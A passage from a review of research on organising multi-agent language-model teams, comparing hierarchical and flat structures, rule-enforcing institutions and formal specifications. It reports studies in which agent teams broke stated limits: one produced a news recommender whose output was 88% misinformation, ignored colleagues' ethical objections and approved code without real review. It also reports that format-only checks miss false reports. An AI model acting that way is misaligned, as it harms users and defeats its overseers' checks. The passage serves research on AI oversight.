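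They trace the loss to the revisions. The hierarchical writer's first draft was indistinguishable from the flat team's report on every measure of the text. The final reports used 53% more words such as "may" and "could", and each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. They argue that a model under orders hedges its claims instead of improving them. This is plausible, but the manager decided when to demand a revision, so the runs with more revisions may have been the harder ones. The hierarchical manager also read the team's entire shared record after every step, whereas the flat manager read only the latest contribution, so the teams differed in slightly more than one link.

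Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *OrgAgent*. Their hierarchy imitates a company. Three executives plan, a drafter and a reviewer do the work with occasional help from a specialist, and two officers settle the final answer and check its format. In the flat version, nearly the same agents work as a single group of peers. They tested both versions with three models on three sets of questions and scored the answers against an answer key.

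| Questions | GPT-5 mini, flat → hierarchy | GPT-OSS-120B, flat → hierarchy | Llama 3.1 8B, flat → hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from several passages (MuSiQue) | 50 → 69 | 48 → 58 | 15 → 33 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 62 → 65 | 69 → 60 | 37 → 34 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 29 → 63 | 31 → 63 | 28 → 45 |

The hierarchy won in seven of nine cases and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine.

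Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only offer an opinion. Wang and colleagues' results fit this, since their questions have short answers. Neither experiment tested it, though, because neither varied how easy the same task was to check.

The two studies also use "flat" for different things. In Wang and colleagues' study, the flat team is seven peers in a long discussion. It used about 13,000 tokens on a reading question that a single agent answered with 425, and answered only slightly better, so it was easy to beat. In Agachan and colleagues' study, each agent in the flat team works once, in a fixed order, and reads what came before, much like the Sequential scheme in Dochkina's experiment. So two of the three studies favour a fixed order in which no agent has the authority to overrule the others, and Wang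 and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

### A better structure or a stronger model?

The effort or money spent designing an organisation could instead go towards a better model. Han (2026) compares the two directly in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* He defines an institution by four rules, which set who can see and report what, which reports enter the shared record, how the record changes, and how the deciding agent sees it. Ordinary programs apply these rules, so an institution in this sense is closer to a formal specification than a role prompt is.

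One of his tests is a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. A card might rule out answers K and E, for instance, and no single worker's cards are enough. With the institution, it goes like this:

1. Each worker copies its cards into a fixed format.
2. A program compares each copy with the card the worker saw and rejects any that don't match.
3. The program puts the accepted clues into one table.
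4. A final agent reads the table and answers.

In Han's experiments, an institution of four workers with four different cards each, all running the small model Llama 3.1 8B, solved all 50 puzzles. Llama 3.3 70B, with the same number of calls but no institution, solved 42%. When Han used three workers with two cards each, the institution still ran, but most of the clues never reached the final agent and accuracy fell to 26%. The advantage therefore came from getting the clues to the final agent, not from the workflow alone.

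In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Agents that voted or debated tended to accept it, and a small model with a program that checked each report against its source beat the large model by 68 points. Han also found that checking reports against their sources was 50 points better than checking only their format. This is a risk for anyone who connects a model to an institution through typed messages, because a false report in the correct format passes a format check.

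On other tasks, stronger models benefited less from rules. Han gave three frontier models tasks such as keeping a record up to date and passing questions to the right expert, with and without valid rules. DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot from the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, because it could already work out the same thing from the raw material. Han ran only ten matched trials per task and did not test the clue puzzle. He also found that a trained ranking program could beat a hand-written rule at choosing relevant passages. He concludes that an institution is worth having only while it repairs something the model can't repair alone.

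This seems right to me for tasks of this kind, but the clue puzzle makes the institution look better than it should. The program that checked the copies had access to the original cards, and a few more lines of code could have solved the puzzle without any model. An auction house would be doing the same if it asked buyers whether they had paid when it already knew.

Han also simulated groups in which some members profit from false reports. When audits couldn't tell false reports from true ones, no level of sanction improved the group's accuracy. When they could, auditing one report in ten raised accuracy from 27% to 54%. The members were simple programs, and when Han replaced them with language models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to audits.

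### More effective, and further from the specification

All the scores so far measure how good the result is, not whether the group respected limits on how to get it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1. They compared one agent with a team of agents in assigned roles on 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with acceptable conduct.

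In ten of the tasks, which Shen and colleagues based on real enforcement actions by US agencies, a consultancy must write a proposal. In one, a bank wants to earn more from borrowers who keep extending their loans, many of whom are poor or belong to minority groups. In the other two tasks, a software team must produce a news recommender and a policy on which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, respectively.

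| Tasks | Effectiveness | Adherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | How well the proposal serves the client, scored by models with a rubric from consulting competitions | How well it fits principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the published document that Anthropic trains its models to follow |
| News recommender | Total views of the 50 recommended articles | Share of those articles that is misinformation |
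| Sepsis policy | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

On average, the teams were more effective than single agents but adhered less. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for adherence on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they refused more often and refusals score highly, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who wrote them found the same pattern (0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, on a scale from 0 to 1).

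The effectiveness result is harder to interpret. Under the consultancy rubric, a proposal loses points if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a single agent that objected to the request was bound to score lower. This doesn't affect the adherence gap or the software tasks, where a program computed the scores.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. When a manager splits a task, each agent sees its own part, and a limit that nobody writes into the parts tends to get lost. The news task required that less than 5% of the recommended articles be misinformation. In one pair of runs, the single agent penalised suspicious articles in its ranking formula, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation, still four times the limit. In the team, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the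 most suspicious articles first. The team's recommendations were 88% misinformation and got about 50% more views than the single agent's.

The second cause was that objections did not spread. Consultancy agents who raised ethical concerns found that colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In the software team, every piece of code needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it. Shen and colleagues also report that simple review steps did not close the gap.

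This result varies by model and task, so it is not a general law about organisations. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the adherence gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 for consultancy and almost vanished for sepsis, but stayed the same for news. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on adherence with or without a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails.

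The study also provides little evidence for either side on the shape of an organisation. Shen and colleagues randomly sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, different mixtures of roles, and flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke or random connections. The shape hardly mattered, though hierarchies and hubs did slightly worse on both scores. Having a team at all made a difference, as did whether its agents' prompts told them to ignore ethics.

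### Changing one part of an organisation at a time

If a hierarchical team beats a flat one, the cause could be its roles, the way its members coordinate, or the procedure that merges their answers. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents IMACS, a framework in which a designer can change each of the three separately. The roles and the coordination mechanism are set in a configuration file. The merging procedure, called the protocol, is a separate program that runs, for example, a vote or a debate.

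Many companies label one person as accountable for each piece of work. In their most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues moved this label between two members of the same team, a chair running GLM-5.2 and a critic running DeepSeek, and measured the effect.

- The voting and debate protocols never read the label. Average scores stayed within 0.04 of each other wherever the label was.
- One protocol lets the accountable agent merge everyone's drafts into the final answer. On a set of questions that require several documents, moving the label to the critic raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42, and the critic came out ahead in all three repeats.
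- Another protocol always gives the merging to the chair. Moving the label had no consistent effect there.

So the label mattered when a program acted on it, because it changed which model wrote the answer. The better placement varied with the models and the questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers must retest an organisation for each set of models.

Each score is based on ten questions, and the framework's voting runs on identical teams differed by up to about 0.17 by chance alone. The paper also claims that the choice of organisation matters in its own right, because scores for the same protocol differed by up to 0.20 across three preset teams, one of which imitates the ministries of Tang-dynasty China. This claim is weak, because a gap of 0.20 in a single run is hardly larger than the chance variation. No protocol clearly beat the best single model.

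Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) had asked for this kind of test in general terms in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They count an organisational principle as constructive only if it raises a system's expected performance over a baseline on a given set of tasks. They accept that organisation science has much to offer, but argue that a group of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organisation it imitates, because language models lack the experience that shaped human institutions, are easier to manipulate in groups, and drift out of their assigned roles in long conversations.

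The last point criticises the same flexibility that Dochkina admires. Flexibility is useful if the role is a way of approaching a problem, but dangerous if someone else relies on the role. Xian and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest, for example, giving some agents the job of catching other agents' failures, and limiting debate, because a moderate amount seems to help but too much seems to do harm. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that designers usually pick a coordination pattern by analogy with human organisations or by trial and error, when they could derive it from the structure of the task.

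### Which results bear on a formal specification?

None of these studies ran MOISE, ISLANDER, OperA or InstAL. Most of what they call structure is prompts and message routing. The table shows what software enforced in each study, regardless of what the models did.

| Study | What the designers varied | What software enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dochkina | Who chooses roles, and what agents see | The order of turns |
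| Agachan and colleagues | Whether the manager's criticism obliges | The limit of two revisions, but not the duty to revise |
| Wang and colleagues | Layers or a group of peers | The order of the layers |
| Han | Which reports count | Admission to the shared record |
| Shen and colleagues | One agent or a team | Who can email whom, and approval before code counts as done |
| Chen and colleagues | Who is accountable, and the protocol | Who writes the final answer |

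None of these experiments gave a language model a duty with a deadline and had a program record a violation if the model missed it. Agachan and colleagues use the closest vocabulary, but they note that a worker who ignored the manager would have faced no consequences. Han's mechanism is the most similar, because his programs refuse false reports as a governor refuses an invalid bid.

The word "role" also causes confusion. Dochkina's argument concerns specialisms, such as analyst or architect, whereas the roles in a specification carry rights and duties. The auction house has an auctioneer because somebody must be able to close a lot and the buyers must not be allowed to, rather than because one agent is unusually good at it. Buyer 1's model could easily switch to acting as auctioneer, which is a reason to write the restriction down. Dochkina's agents also all worked for the same mission,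 while buyers in an auction want different things and belong to different people.

She would still keep some rules. She proposes that people alone set a system's mission and values, that people approve its standards and auditing, and that agents freely adjust only their working procedures. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* proposes a similar division, "fluid where work varies and rigid where accountability must survive". OperA's landmarks already allow this division, as does LAMAS's separation of positions from the agents that fill them.

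Some design advice probably carries over, but this is a guess, since nobody has tested such systems. Suppose the auction house also has its own team of agents that write the catalogue. The specification could let them choose who researches a painting and who drafts the entry. In MOISE, that means permitting several roles to take on each mission instead of obliging one. The specification should also let each agent read the others' finished work, which JaCaMo's boards could support if agents post their results there. The results on revision suggest that a senior agent should be able to reject an entry for a checkable fault, such as a wrong date, but only comment on its style.

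A limit that applies to the whole job should be enforced at the last step, so that it isn't lost when the work is divided. If the catalogue must not attribute a painting to an artist without a document, a program can refuse to publish any entry that lacks one. A line in the manager's prompt might never reach the agent who writes the attribution. The program would still need a way to tell whether the document is genuine, because checking that the field is filled in only checks the format. If the house calls one agent accountable for the catalogue, that label has no effect until a program lets only that agent publish.
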